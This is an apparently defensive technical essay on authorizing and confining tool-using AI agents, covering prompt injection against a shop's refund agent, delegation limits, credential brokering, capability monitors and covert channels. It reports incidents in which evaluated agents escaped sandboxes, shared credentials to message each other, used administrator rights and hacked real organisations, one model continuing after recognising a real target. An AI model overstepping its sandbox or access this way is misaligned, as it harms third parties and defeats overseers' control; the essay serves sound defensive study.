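The host takes *p* from the channel and *t* from its own clock. It gets *r* by resolving the arguments to an actual order and account. Liu uses nearly the same check in the Handle-Capability Protocol, a system for authorizing tool calls, and adds that a person's approval cannot make up for a missing grant.

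For the refund, *p* is the payments agent, *o* is `issue_refund`, and *r* is $180 from order 5512 to the account in the email. The result depends on how the shop has written the grant:

```
A.  any order, any account, up to $200              → allowed
B.  any order, only to the account that paid,
    up to $200                                      → refused
C.  one order, only to the account that paid,
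    once, within 7 days of the customer's request   → no such grant exists
```

The shop currently uses grant A. Grant B stops the theft, but the payments agent could still refund a real customer who had not asked for a refund. With grant C, the host creates a grant only after the customer has logged in to the shop's website and requested a refund, so an email or a note cannot create one. However, customers who email the shop must then log in or wait for an employee.

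Checking who owns the resource can't replace checking the grant. Liu tested a server that let callers read only their own items, and it refused a read by someone the owner had given access to. The same rule would block every refund in the shop, because the orders belong to the customers, not the payments agent.

### Delegation that can only narrow

An agent that starts a sub-agent has to give it some authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several forms of delegation. In full delegation, the sub-agent may do anything its parent may do. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, conditional delegation applies only in stated circumstances, and group delegation requires several principals to agree. A sub-agent that writes on its parent's channel has full delegation, even if no one intended it.

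For scoped delegation, the host needs a rule that prevents the sub-agent from getting more than its parent has. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, state it as five conditions:

```
purpose(child)     is within  purpose(parent)
labels(child)      ⊆          labels(parent)
operations(child)  ⊆          operations(parent)
sinks(child)       ⊆          sinks(parent)
depth(child)       <          depth(parent)
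```

Labels mark kinds of data, such as confidential contract clauses. Sinks are the places data may go, and depth is the number of further times an agent may pass the authority on. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent that may send text only to the user. If the contract contains a planted instruction to send the text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the transfer because that address is not among the sub-agent's sinks. The sub-agent can't add the address to its sinks or create another sub-agent that has it.

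*AgentCap* (2026) rejects a request for wider authority as malformed, so no policy can approve it. Each time an agent uses delegated authority, the system checks every link from that agent back to the original grant, without relying on earlier checks.

Spending limits need more care, because several sub-agents can draw on one limit. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the budgets of all sub-agents running at the same time must together fit within what the parent has left. Suppose the payments agent has already refunded $400 today and wants to give two sub-agents $400 each:

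```
left today:                  $1,000 − $400 = $600
each sub-agent by itself:    $400 ≤ $600
both together:               $800 > $600
```

The host can give the second sub-agent at most $200. As with one-use approvals, it has to check and reserve each amount in one indivisible step. If the work needs more than the parent has, the paper requires a new grant from an independent authority.

Revoking a parent agent's authority should also revoke that of all its descendants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that stops while its sub-agents continue unseen, and presents this as a sign of gaps in how the system manages agents' identities and life cycles. The fix is to pass the stop signal down the chain and check current authority before every privileged action. A disconnected sub-agent may not get the signal in time, so *AOS* recommends short-lived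 grants for high-risk actions.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their monitor on 45 attacks across five office workflows, and paired each attack with a harmless version of the task. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 84.4 to 20 per cent. The paper also proves that no monitor that ignores both the content and the quantity of data can prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

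Narrowing also doesn't control what agents pass to each other. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) deals with data owned by another organisation. The owner limits what any sub-agent may obtain, and the agent holding the data can narrow that access further. But the parent can look something up itself and paste the answer into the sub-agent's prompt.

### When a chain becomes one identity

Many hosts flatten the chain of delegation by sending every request to an outside service under one identity. If the shop logs in to the payment provider once for all its agents, the provider cannot apply a lower limit to a sub-agent or cut off one sub-agent without cutting off the rest. Its log also shows the same name for a refund the owner requested and a refund that began with a stranger's email.

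A list of everyone in the chain would repair the log but not the limits. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes this point about token exchange, an OAuth method for obtaining one token on the basis of another. The new token can name each party that has acted so far, but nothing in the method computes a smaller permission at each step. In Muruaga's own design, trusted code combines the parent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

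```
resources     = parent's ∩ role's
actions       = parent's ∩ role's
data classes  = parent's ∩ role's
prohibitions  = parent's ∪ role's
```

Each prohibition bars a combination of actions in the same session, such as reading confidential records and sending outside email. They accumulate down the chain, so a sub-agent keeps every prohibition its parent had.

A chain also loses information when agents pass tasks on in their own words. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that summarises the user's request for a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a valid credential but only a partial account of what the user wanted. A host can avoid some of this loss by attaching the original request, or a reference to it, to every later call.

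These rules don't automatically cover the shop's refund, because the payments agent is not a sub-agent of the inbox agent. The host could treat the note as a request from the inbox agent and allow only what both agents may do. The two agents share no permissions, so the host would refuse the refund. It would also refuse every genuine refund request that arrived by email, so it would need a way to get approval from someone with authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports this approach, since it says that output from an earlier agent is never proof of authorization.

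### aiAuthZ: tying each call to a person

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that identifies the person behind a call from signed messages. Each user has a secret key, which the user's software combines with each message to produce a message authentication code:

```
tag = MAC( user's key,
           user, session, digest of message, random number, time )
```

The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It checks each message's tag, rejects messages whose timestamp is more than five minutes off and accepts each random number only once. The first verified message ties the session to its user. Every later tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that user's policy to the call. The policy specifies which roles may use each tool, with which arguments and how often. A statement in a retrieved document that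 the owner has approved something changes neither the session's user nor the policy.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from a study of misbehaving agents in a live environment. Each model ran each scenario five times and failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in half the scenarios.

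The gateway let no dangerous call through for any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the setup, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the caller was never the owner. Still, the result shows that an operator's protection need not vary with the choice of model.

A comparison on nine case studies better isolates the benefit of checking identity. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner legitimately needs. A policy that doesn't take the requester's identity into account can only allow that tool for everyone or block it for everyone. Kodathala wrote both versions, modelling the weaker one on another published system, so the comparison is between components, not finished products.

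On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made towards the attacker's goals. It blocked them using a list of known payees. Identity played no part, because the planted instructions acted under the same user as the real task. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered both models' task completion rate in the runs without an attack from 100 to 80 per cent. No attack reached its goal even without the gateway, so in this test the list reduced usefulness without measurably improving security.

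The same weakness affects the shop. Suppose the owner signs the message "Work through today's notes", and the payments agent reads the false note. The gateway has correctly tied the session to the owner, who may issue refunds, so the signature does not stop the refund. Kodathala acknowledges that when an injection acts under the active user's own authority, only that user's rules on arguments and frequency restrain it. In this case, a list of known payees would stop the refund.

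The gateway also covers only the tools called through it, and a series of permitted calls can still together cause harm. Because the gateway holds a copy of each user's key, its records can't prove to a distrustful outsider that the user sent a message.

### Liu's benchmark: which checks matter

Liu's benchmark examines whether protection depends on where a system makes its checks. It starts from eight invariants, which are rules that must hold for every call:

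1. A tool's description gives nobody any authority.
2. An approval works only together with a matching grant.
3. Trusted code determines which resource a call will affect.
4. Grants, handles and saved state work only for their own principal.
5. Each call needs a grant that covers its operation and resource and is still valid.
6. An explicit transfer of data needs permission at both the source and the target.
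7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. Protocol messages and approvals count only in the context for which they were issued, and each approval only once.

Liu's central runtime and gateway both enforce these rules. Liu also ran weaker configurations on the same 18 violations and 25 legitimate tasks. The ordinary controls in the table include a scan of tool descriptions, an ownership check and approval prompts.

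| Configuration | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ordinary controls, operator approves every prompt | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Ordinary controls, operator declines high-risk prompts | 3 of 18, with 1 unclear | 14 of 25 |
| Central runtime with the eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway with the eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

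The runtime and the gateway protected equally well because they made the same checks on the same facts, so an operator can choose between them on other grounds. The runtime keeps a fuller history of each task, but its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.7 megabytes for the gateway. One person wrote both systems and the tests, so the two systems' matching results don't show that another team would implement the rules correctly.

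Liu removed the runtime's checks one at a time to see what each contributed. Removing the comparison of calls with grants had the largest effect, allowing six more violations to succeed. Removing the check on the actual resource let none of the 18 violations through, but only because none of them exercised that check. In a separate test that did, removing it led to an unauthorized read.

Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never attempted the attacker's goal, although the planted text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro achieved four of the attacker's goals when nothing checked its calls, including a transfer of money and a phishing link sent to a colleague. When Liu ran it again with each system checking its calls, the gateway blocked all seven attacking calls and the runtime blocked all three. With so few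 attempts, the overall drop in successful attacks was not statistically significant. In a later test, three other models never attempted the attacker's goal, even when unprotected.

The checks made the agents somewhat less useful. With no attack, gpt-6.1-sol completed 19 of the 24 tasks directly, 16 through the gateway and 17 through the runtime. The systems sometimes refused a call because its date, title or channel name differed from the one in the grant. Liu replayed 241 refused changes from both studies and found that 219 differed substantively from the permitted ones, while only one had the same effect. But a different action can still be acceptable, such as booking a suitable meeting an hour later than expected.

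Liu derived the grants from the benchmark's own solutions, so they listed exactly the changes each task required. A real operator has no such list and would have to work out what its users want before writing grants this precise. Even then, the grants would not track a secret that an agent passes on as an ordinary argument.

### IntentFlow: comparing arguments with the request

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents IntentFlow, which compares a call's arguments with what the user asked for. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a summary "to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on where values come from accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source, even though the user never authorized that recipient.

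IntentFlow first turns the request into an intent contract, a structured list of the authorized action and its recipient, file, date and so on. It then checks the arguments that determine whom or what the call affects:

```
safe(value, argument)  ⇔  the user's intent authorizes the value
                          and the value's source is acceptable
                              for that argument
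```

A directory written by hand maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. The check on text fields is looser because the agent usually has to write their content itself.

Ameur and colleagues tested the system on 200 synthetic attacks and on 50 cases in which the wrong value came from a trusted source. The table also gives the share of harmless tasks that each method completed. The CaMeL and Progent rows are results for simplified versions that the researchers wrote themselves, so they don't show how the original systems would rank.

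| Method | 200 attacks: succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | 50 trusted but wrong values: succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the value only | 50.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intent only | 37.0% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| CaMeL-style | 37.0% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Progent-style | 18.0% | 93% | 78% | 92% |
| IntentFlow | 12.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed text, such as the subject of an email or the contents of a file. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, files and similar arguments succeeded. The 12 per cent therefore depends largely on how many text attacks the researchers included. IntentFlow blocked all 20 attacks adapted from AgentDojo but completed only 75 per cent of the harmless tasks, while the Progent-style method blocked 19 and completed every harmless task. In a live test, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini proposed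 a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

These results assume that IntentFlow already has the correct intent and information on which documents contain planted text. It also depends on identifying the arguments that determine whom a call affects. When Ameur and colleagues had the software infer these arguments for tools from other developers, it missed 25.9 per cent of them, which would then escape the strict check.

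For the shop's refund, the account is one of the arguments that need the strict check. The owner's request to work through the notes names no account, so IntentFlow would find nothing to authorize the account in the note. But if the host passed the email to IntentFlow as the user's request, the account would match that request exactly. So the host must establish whose words count as a request before IntentFlow can protect anything.

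### Whether intent can be written down

Arguably, nobody can fully write down what a user wants. A request such as "triage these tickets" sets a goal but, as Surapani and colleagues note, doesn't state the permitted operations, recipients or time limits. People also leave out conditions that seem obvious, and they often discover what they want only when they see a result, so a host can't enforce everything they want.

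*Agenra* gives an example in which an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice. The rules allow one attempt to send a message, which must go to Alice's address and contain only public information. An agent could follow these rules and still use up the attempt by sending Alice unrelated public text. Requiring the text to come from the program that removes private fields helps, but an agent could run that program on an attacker's document. A further rule naming the original report as the program's input closes this gap. The developers found these gaps by examining one small task closely, and few operators will do the same for every task their agents perform.

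Muruaga tests a rough statement of intent, in which the person who starts a session declares which resources and actions are permitted and which are forbidden. The tests inserted the attacker's call directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have made it. The statement reduced the success rate of destructive attempts from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and of manipulation attempts from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. With the full set of checks, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The checks work on types of action, so a harmful call of the same type as the user's task can still pass.

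The objection therefore rules out a complete statement of intent, but a useful check needs much less. For a refund, the shop needs to know who requested it, which order it concerns, where the money should go and how much is due. It already stores most of these facts. The agent can still word the confirmation, because a clumsy sentence does little harm and the owner can correct it later. South and colleagues suggest turning permissions that people give in ordinary language into rules they can review, which seems practical for a short list like this one.

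If the request leaves one of these facts open, the host can ask a person, much as Kairos defers uncertain effects to an oracle. In a test of IntentFlow with database and web addresses that were hard to identify, refusing every unclear case let only 14 of 30 ordinary tasks finish. Asking the user raised this to 28, but the test assumed the user always answered correctly. Real users will do worse, particularly if asked often, so the host should save its questions for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

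A tool call doesn't contain everything that matters to the shop. A customer can log in, report an undamaged item as broken and request a refund to the account that paid for it. The request does come from the customer, and every argument in the call matches it, so the host should release the refund unless the shop has a person inspect the item first.

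## Tool provisioning and its misconfigurations

The host enforces all the shop's refund rules in one check before it runs `issue_refund`. If an agent can reach the payment provider by another route, the host can't intercept the call or refuse it.

Tool provisioning means choosing and configuring the tools, credentials and network destinations an agent can reach. The resulting list is part of the trusted computing base because a single wrong entry can give an agent a way around every check. The authentication of tool calls also depends on the list, because its first premise is that calls reach the tool only through the host.

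### Six mistakes and the assumptions behind them

| Mistake | What the operator assumed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A second tool has the same power as a checked one, but its calls avoid the check | The agent would use the checked tool | Move the check to a point both tools must pass, or remove one of them |
| A general tool, such as a command line, is available beside a narrow one | The agent would use the general tool only for the chores the operator had in mind | Remove it, or confine everything it starts |
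| The agent can read a credential | Only the tool would read it | Keep the credential on the host's side |
| Several agents use one service account | Agents with separate tasks are separate callers | Give each agent its own account |
| A permitted service has wider reach than the agent | An agent without an internet connection cannot reach the internet | Limit the service's own connections |
| A test environment has a connection to the internet | The environment was sealed | Try the connection before every run |

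After Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, an unchecked second tool let it do so. Kodathala observed agents using built-in tools that remained enabled beside the gateway. Zhang (2026) identifies the error in *Agent libOS*: a confirmation step in a wrapper, the code that presents a tool to the model, is not enough if the code that changes the file or account can also run without the wrapper.

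A general tool may have more power than its operator realises. During training at OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a local test website, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used them to finish the task. With an ordinary user's rights, it could have used the browser only for browsing. OpenAI found this case when it reviewed its training records.

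Agents can also gain access to credentials after the operator has finished the setup. In one of OpenAI's test runs, earlier agents left material in a part of a shared service that anyone could read without logging in, and later agents used it to regain administrator access to the service. Provisioning therefore includes removing what a finished task leaves behind.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off so that the results show what a model can do. In July 2026, agents in such a test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

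The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a commercial program that stores and distributes packages. OpenAI ran its own copy. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this service had internet access solely to download packages. OpenAI assumed that agents could use the service only to get packages, but it had flaws that let them use its connection for other purposes.

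OpenAI also expected agents with separate tasks to stay isolated, but many of their sandboxes used the same credential for the package service. Agents used that credential to leave messages for other agents. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the credential permitted it.

After agents took over the service and caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the agents still had access to a service with its own internet connection. On 8 July they got out through it again, using a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

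On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and shut down the evaluation. It first blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes and later removed the package service from them. OpenAI's technical report also describes longer-term changes, including two independent layers of network isolation for risky workloads and further controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

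An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not yet understand its implications when it dealt with the outage in July.

### An open connection at a testing company

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for several AI developers. The models' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

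Anthropic assumed that the environments had no internet connection and told the models so in the prompt. But the connection was open, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup and neither had noticed. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

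The false statement in the prompt probably made this more likely, since a model told there is no internet has some reason to treat a real website as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims about the environment.

Anthropic also could not rely on the models' judgement in place of a closed connection. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

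Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By default, its cyber evaluations now run without internet access, and the only outside connection goes to the model. Testers must verify this configuration before each evaluation. A classifier also checks for escape attempts and blocks them before the tool call runs, a form of output interception.

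Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. It had assumed its model was in a closed test, but according to Reuters (2026), an error by its testing partner had given the model internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The partner was again Irregular, which told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Meta declined to give NPR more details about what its model had done. OpenAI (2026) reported that the same misconfiguration had also let its models reach a real website.

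Irregular, the testing company, gives the fullest account of the repair in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It reports that it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It also plans to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions, and to recheck every test before each run.

One reason for the repeated checks is that an environment can become unsafe without anyone changing it. People register new domains all the time, so a name that is unused when engineers build a test may belong to someone by the time they run it. In one test, Irregular's engineers gave the target a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real domain that their initial check had missed. The name would have done no harm if the connection had been closed.

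### Wrong settings and faulty software

A misconfiguration is a mistake in the operator's settings, which the software then applies as written. A software flaw is a mistake in the code, and it can let an agent bypass settings that are correct.

Operators can find a misconfiguration by reading the settings or trying the connection, and can usually correct it themselves. These checks may not reveal an unknown flaw, and someone else often has to write the fix. Until then, only another barrier without the same flaw can help.

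Irregular's open connection was a misconfiguration. Anthropic contrasts its own models, which went out through an open path, with OpenAI's, which exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. The contrast is fair, but OpenAI's provisioning decisions determined how much an agent gained by exploiting the flaw. OpenAI had connected the package service to the internet and given many agents the same credential. If the service had held only preloaded packages and had no outside connection, an agent that took it over would have been much further from the internet.

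A permission can also be too broad even when it works as intended. OpenAI's August report describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. The Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The settings were as the Institute wanted them, and no sandbox failed. A list of permitted download sites would have matched the Institute's intention more closely but made the test somewhat less realistic.

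### Building the list from nothing

The shop can avoid most of these mistakes by building its agents' access in this order:

1. Start with no tools, no credentials and no network connections.
2. Add operations by name, each as narrow as the task allows.
3. Fix the destination and the credential for each operation on the host's side, where the model cannot choose them.
4. Attach the secret only after the host has allowed the call.
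5. Withdraw tools when the task ends or when the agent reads untrusted material.
6. Try all other routes from inside the agent's environment and confirm that they fail.

Mistakes are easier to notice when the operator starts with no tools and adds the ones the agent needs. If the operator forgets one, the agent can't do part of its job and someone soon complains. Nothing appears to be wrong when an operator starts with a full set and forgets to remove a tool. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a default of no access for the same reason.

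A named operation is something like "refund an order to the account that paid for it". An entry like "run a command" is too general to be useful, because a command can carry out almost any operation.

Agent libOS, the system that Zhang describes, applies this approach to agents that acquire new tools as they work, for instance by writing one themselves or loading an add-on. Its main principle is that an agent's being able to see a tool gives it no authority to use it. Before anything runs, all of these conditions must hold:

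```
run(agent, request)  ⇔  the agent's process is still live
                        and it has a capability for the request
                        and the current task's ceiling permits it
                        and a fixed policy or a person approves it
                        and enough of its budget remains
                        and trusted code for this operation carries it out
```

A capability here, much like a grant, specifies a resource, the rights to it, any constraints, an expiry time and a number of uses. The ceiling is a separate limit for one task. The payments agent might have a capability for refunds, but the shop can set a ceiling that excludes them while the agent answers a question about delivery. A tool call is allowed only if every condition holds.

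Add-ons often come with a list of the permissions they need. An operator in a hurry might copy this list into the agent's grants, which would let the add-on's developer decide what the agent can do. In Agent libOS, the ordinary form of such a list is only information for the reviewer and grants no authority.

An operator could also easily misread a setting in Zhang's design. In the current format for ceilings, a missing list of permitted effects means no additional limit, while an empty list means that the agent may have no outside effects. In the previous format, an empty list meant no limit. Agent libOS converts old records explicitly so that each keeps its original meaning.

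In tests of the complete runtime, Zhang reports that it completed 33 of 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrong refusals in a separate count of 119. Zhang was testing his own system, and he presents the results as a description of the configuration he ran. He does not claim to provide a sandbox as strong as the kernel's. For example, a local tool server runs with the rights of the host's account, so an operator who adds one has to trust it as much as the host.

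### Secrets the agent never holds

Credential brokering means that a trusted program keeps the secrets and adds the right one to a request just before sending it. The agent writes only the call. In the host's procedure, the broker runs after `decide` has returned ALLOW:

```
send_for(caller, tool, action):           # only after ALLOW
    destination = fixed address for this tool
    secret      = vault[caller, tool]
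    reply       = send(destination, action, secret)
    return reply with any secret removed
```

The destination comes from the host's settings because an agent that could set it in the call could have the broker send the secret to an address the agent chose. The broker looks up secrets by both caller and tool so that agents don't share one account at an outside service. Removing secrets from the reply guards against services that repeat a request's contents in error messages.

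Attaching the secret last keeps it out of refused calls and out of the host's decision records, which people may later read or share.

Anthropic's new practices for testers include keeping API keys for the model outside the test environment. Airlock goes further by putting credentials on a separate protected machine.

Brokering keeps an agent from copying a secret, but the agent can still misuse the tool that the secret unlocks. Brokering also covers only the secrets in the broker's own store. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used credentials that other people had accidentally published on the internet. OpenAI could not have brokered those credentials, and only a limit on which destinations its agents could reach would have kept them from finding and using them.

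### Withdrawing tools

When an agent finishes a task, the host should remove the task's tools and end the matching grants. Restoring a saved session can bring back tools that have since been withdrawn. For example, if the shop restores the payments agent from yesterday's copy, the copy may include a refund tool that the owner withdrew overnight. Agent libOS restores only authority that is still valid, so a withdrawal made after the save overrides the saved state.

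Withdrawing tools during a task is a protection against prompt injection. Before the agent has read anything from a stranger, an injected instruction cannot influence it. Afterwards, every tool it still has is one that such an instruction might use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* expresses the rule as a capability monitor, whose state is simply the set C of tools the agent may use at the moment:

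```
a call to tool t     →  allowed if t ∈ C, otherwise denied
a trusted input v    →  C becomes C ∪ grantOn(v)
an untrusted read    →  C becomes C \ revokeOnU
```

Here `grantOn(v)` is the set of tools that the trusted input v unlocks, and `revokeOnU` is a fixed set that the monitor removes as soon as it allows a read from an untrusted source. (The backslash means "without".)

The paper's main example is an agent that summarises an email for a user called Alice. Earlier in the task it has looked up her private account number. It may read the inbox and fetch web pages, although the summary requires no web page. An injected instruction in the email tells the model to send the number out by fetching a page. With `revokeOnU` = {Fetch}, the run goes like this:

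```
start                        C = {Fetch, Inbox}
read the email               Inbox ∈ C, so allowed;  C = {Inbox}
injected call to Fetch       Fetch ∉ C, so denied
```

The paper judges whether this agent is secure by comparing it with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the reference agent. Alice's reference agent never fetches a page, so it sends the attacker nothing. If `revokeOnU` is empty, the real agent sends the account number, so it is insecure. With the withdrawal in place, the call fails and the attacker sees nothing, so the agent is relatively secure.

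The paper gives a machine-checked proof of a general version. Every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call, that the model obeys injections on a fixed schedule, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages and their order but not their timing.

If the agent loses its sending tool only after reading the email and looking up the secret, an injected call can send the secret out before the tool is gone. Withdrawing the tool between those two steps is still not enough, because the agent may already hold other private data that the call could leak.

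The proof also assumes complete mediation, which a provisioning mistake can undermine. If Alice's agent also had a browser outside the monitor's control, removing Fetch from C would change nothing. Inputs marked as trusted also need checking. For example, the monitor should treat the user's own calendar as untrusted if outsiders can send invitations to it.

### Trying the other routes

The last step is to test from inside the agent's environment, with the agent's own account. For the inbox agent, an engineer would try to connect to the payment provider, the port on which `issue_refund` listens, and an unrelated website. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should also make one permitted request and check that it succeeds, because a broken test could also make the other three fail.

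Watching agents at work is a poor substitute. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the runs it reviewed:

```
141,006 runs ÷ 6 ≈ one run in 23,500
```

Irregular reports that this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Someone watching a few hundred trial runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, but one attempt to open an outside connection would have revealed the fault immediately.

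The test must also cover services the agent may use. The operator should list everything each permitted service can reach and treat those destinations as reachable by the agent. By that rule, OpenAI's agents had an internet connection from the day they got access to the package service.

The shop should run its test at installation and repeat it automatically after every change to a tool, an account or the network. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which may look harmless to the person who makes it.

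Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses before an evaluation. The model examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It must stop and report if it succeeds. This can reveal flaws that checking a fixed list of connections would miss. But an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are no flaws, as Anderson pointed out about the break-in teams of his day.

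### The shop's two agents

| Step | Inbox agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No tools, credentials or connections | The same |
| Named operations | Read mail, write a note | Read an order, read a note, refund an order to the account that paid |
| Destinations and credentials | The shop's mail server; the host holds the mailbox password | The order database and the payment provider; the host holds a separate key for each |
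| When the host attaches the secret | After it allows the read | After it has checked the order, the amount and the customer's request |
| Withdrawal | Everything at the end of the task | The refund tool before the agent reads its first note, and everything at the end of the task |
| Routes that must fail | The payment provider, the refund tool's port, any other website, a script with network access | The payment provider without the refund tool, any website, the file holding the grants |

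The inbox agent no longer has `run_script` with network access. If it needs to sort its notes, the host can run a sorting script in a sandbox that contains only the notes folder.

Withdrawing tools does little to protect this agent, because its job is to write notes after reading mail from strangers. If it lost the note tool at the first email, it could not do that job. A misleading email can therefore still produce a misleading note, so the protection has to be on the payments agent's side.

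For the payments agent, a note is untrusted material. Once it has read one, `issue_refund` is no longer in its set, so the $180 refund to the stranger fails even if the model asks for it. (The paper's proof does not cover this case, since it deals with leaked information and leaves out actions that leak nothing, as well as systems of several agents. The monitor denies the call all the same.)

Genuine refunds then need a separate path. When a customer logs in and requests one, the host can start a fresh session of the payments agent that has the refund tool and contains only the order record. This works only if nothing carries over from earlier sessions, including the agent's saved memory. The host should also leave out the customer's written explanation, which could contain instructions, and let the owner read it.

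### What the agents can no longer do

If most customers use email, the payments agent will save the owner much less work than she had hoped, because an email alone can no longer trigger a refund.

More generally, the capability monitor can stop an agent from completing its task. For example, if reading an email removes the agent's sending tool, the agent can't reply. The paper's security test does not detect this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. The shop therefore has to count completed tasks separately, before and after each restriction.

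Showing an agent fewer tools at a time may reduce its performance only slightly, if at all. In a comparison by Zhang, agents that received groups of tools as they needed them completed 13 of 15 runs fully correctly, the same number as agents that had every tool description from the start. However, a test with 15 runs could easily miss a moderate difference, and this one examined which tools the model could see, not the effect of removing permissions.

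Tests without internet access are less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so these tests may underestimate what attackers could do with a model. Anthropic still allows internet access for some evaluations, after considering whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

Giving a model too few tools can also create risk. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed in their messages to one another. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a model.

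The shop can reduce this risk by giving each agent an additional operation that refers a task to the owner when the agent cannot complete it. The host fixes the recipient, and the operation needs no access to the payment provider. An agent that cannot issue a refund then has a permitted alternative to searching for a way to do so.

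## Side channels that interception leaves open

Suppose the shop's tests all pass, so neither agent can open its own connection and every call goes through the host. The owner then adds a tool that lets the inbox agent answer an email with one of eight standard replies, such as "We have received your message" or "Please log in to request a refund". The host sends the reply to the original sender, and the agent can't add any words.

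A person who writes in often could receive a password from the inbox piece by piece, if they have a code that gives each reply a meaning. No reply would disclose anything on its own, and the host would check each one and find it permitted.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described this kind of leak on shared computers. A customer gives private data to someone else's service program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can use wrong results as evidence for a complaint, but will usually have no sign of a leak.

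Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels are files and other stored values that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill that its owner has to see and that could contain encoded data. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how much the program slows down the computer.

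A side channel is any path that carries information or effects out of the agent but that the host does not treat as an output. Covert channels are side channels. The choice among the eight replies is also one, because the host treats a reply's text as the output but ignores which reply was chosen.

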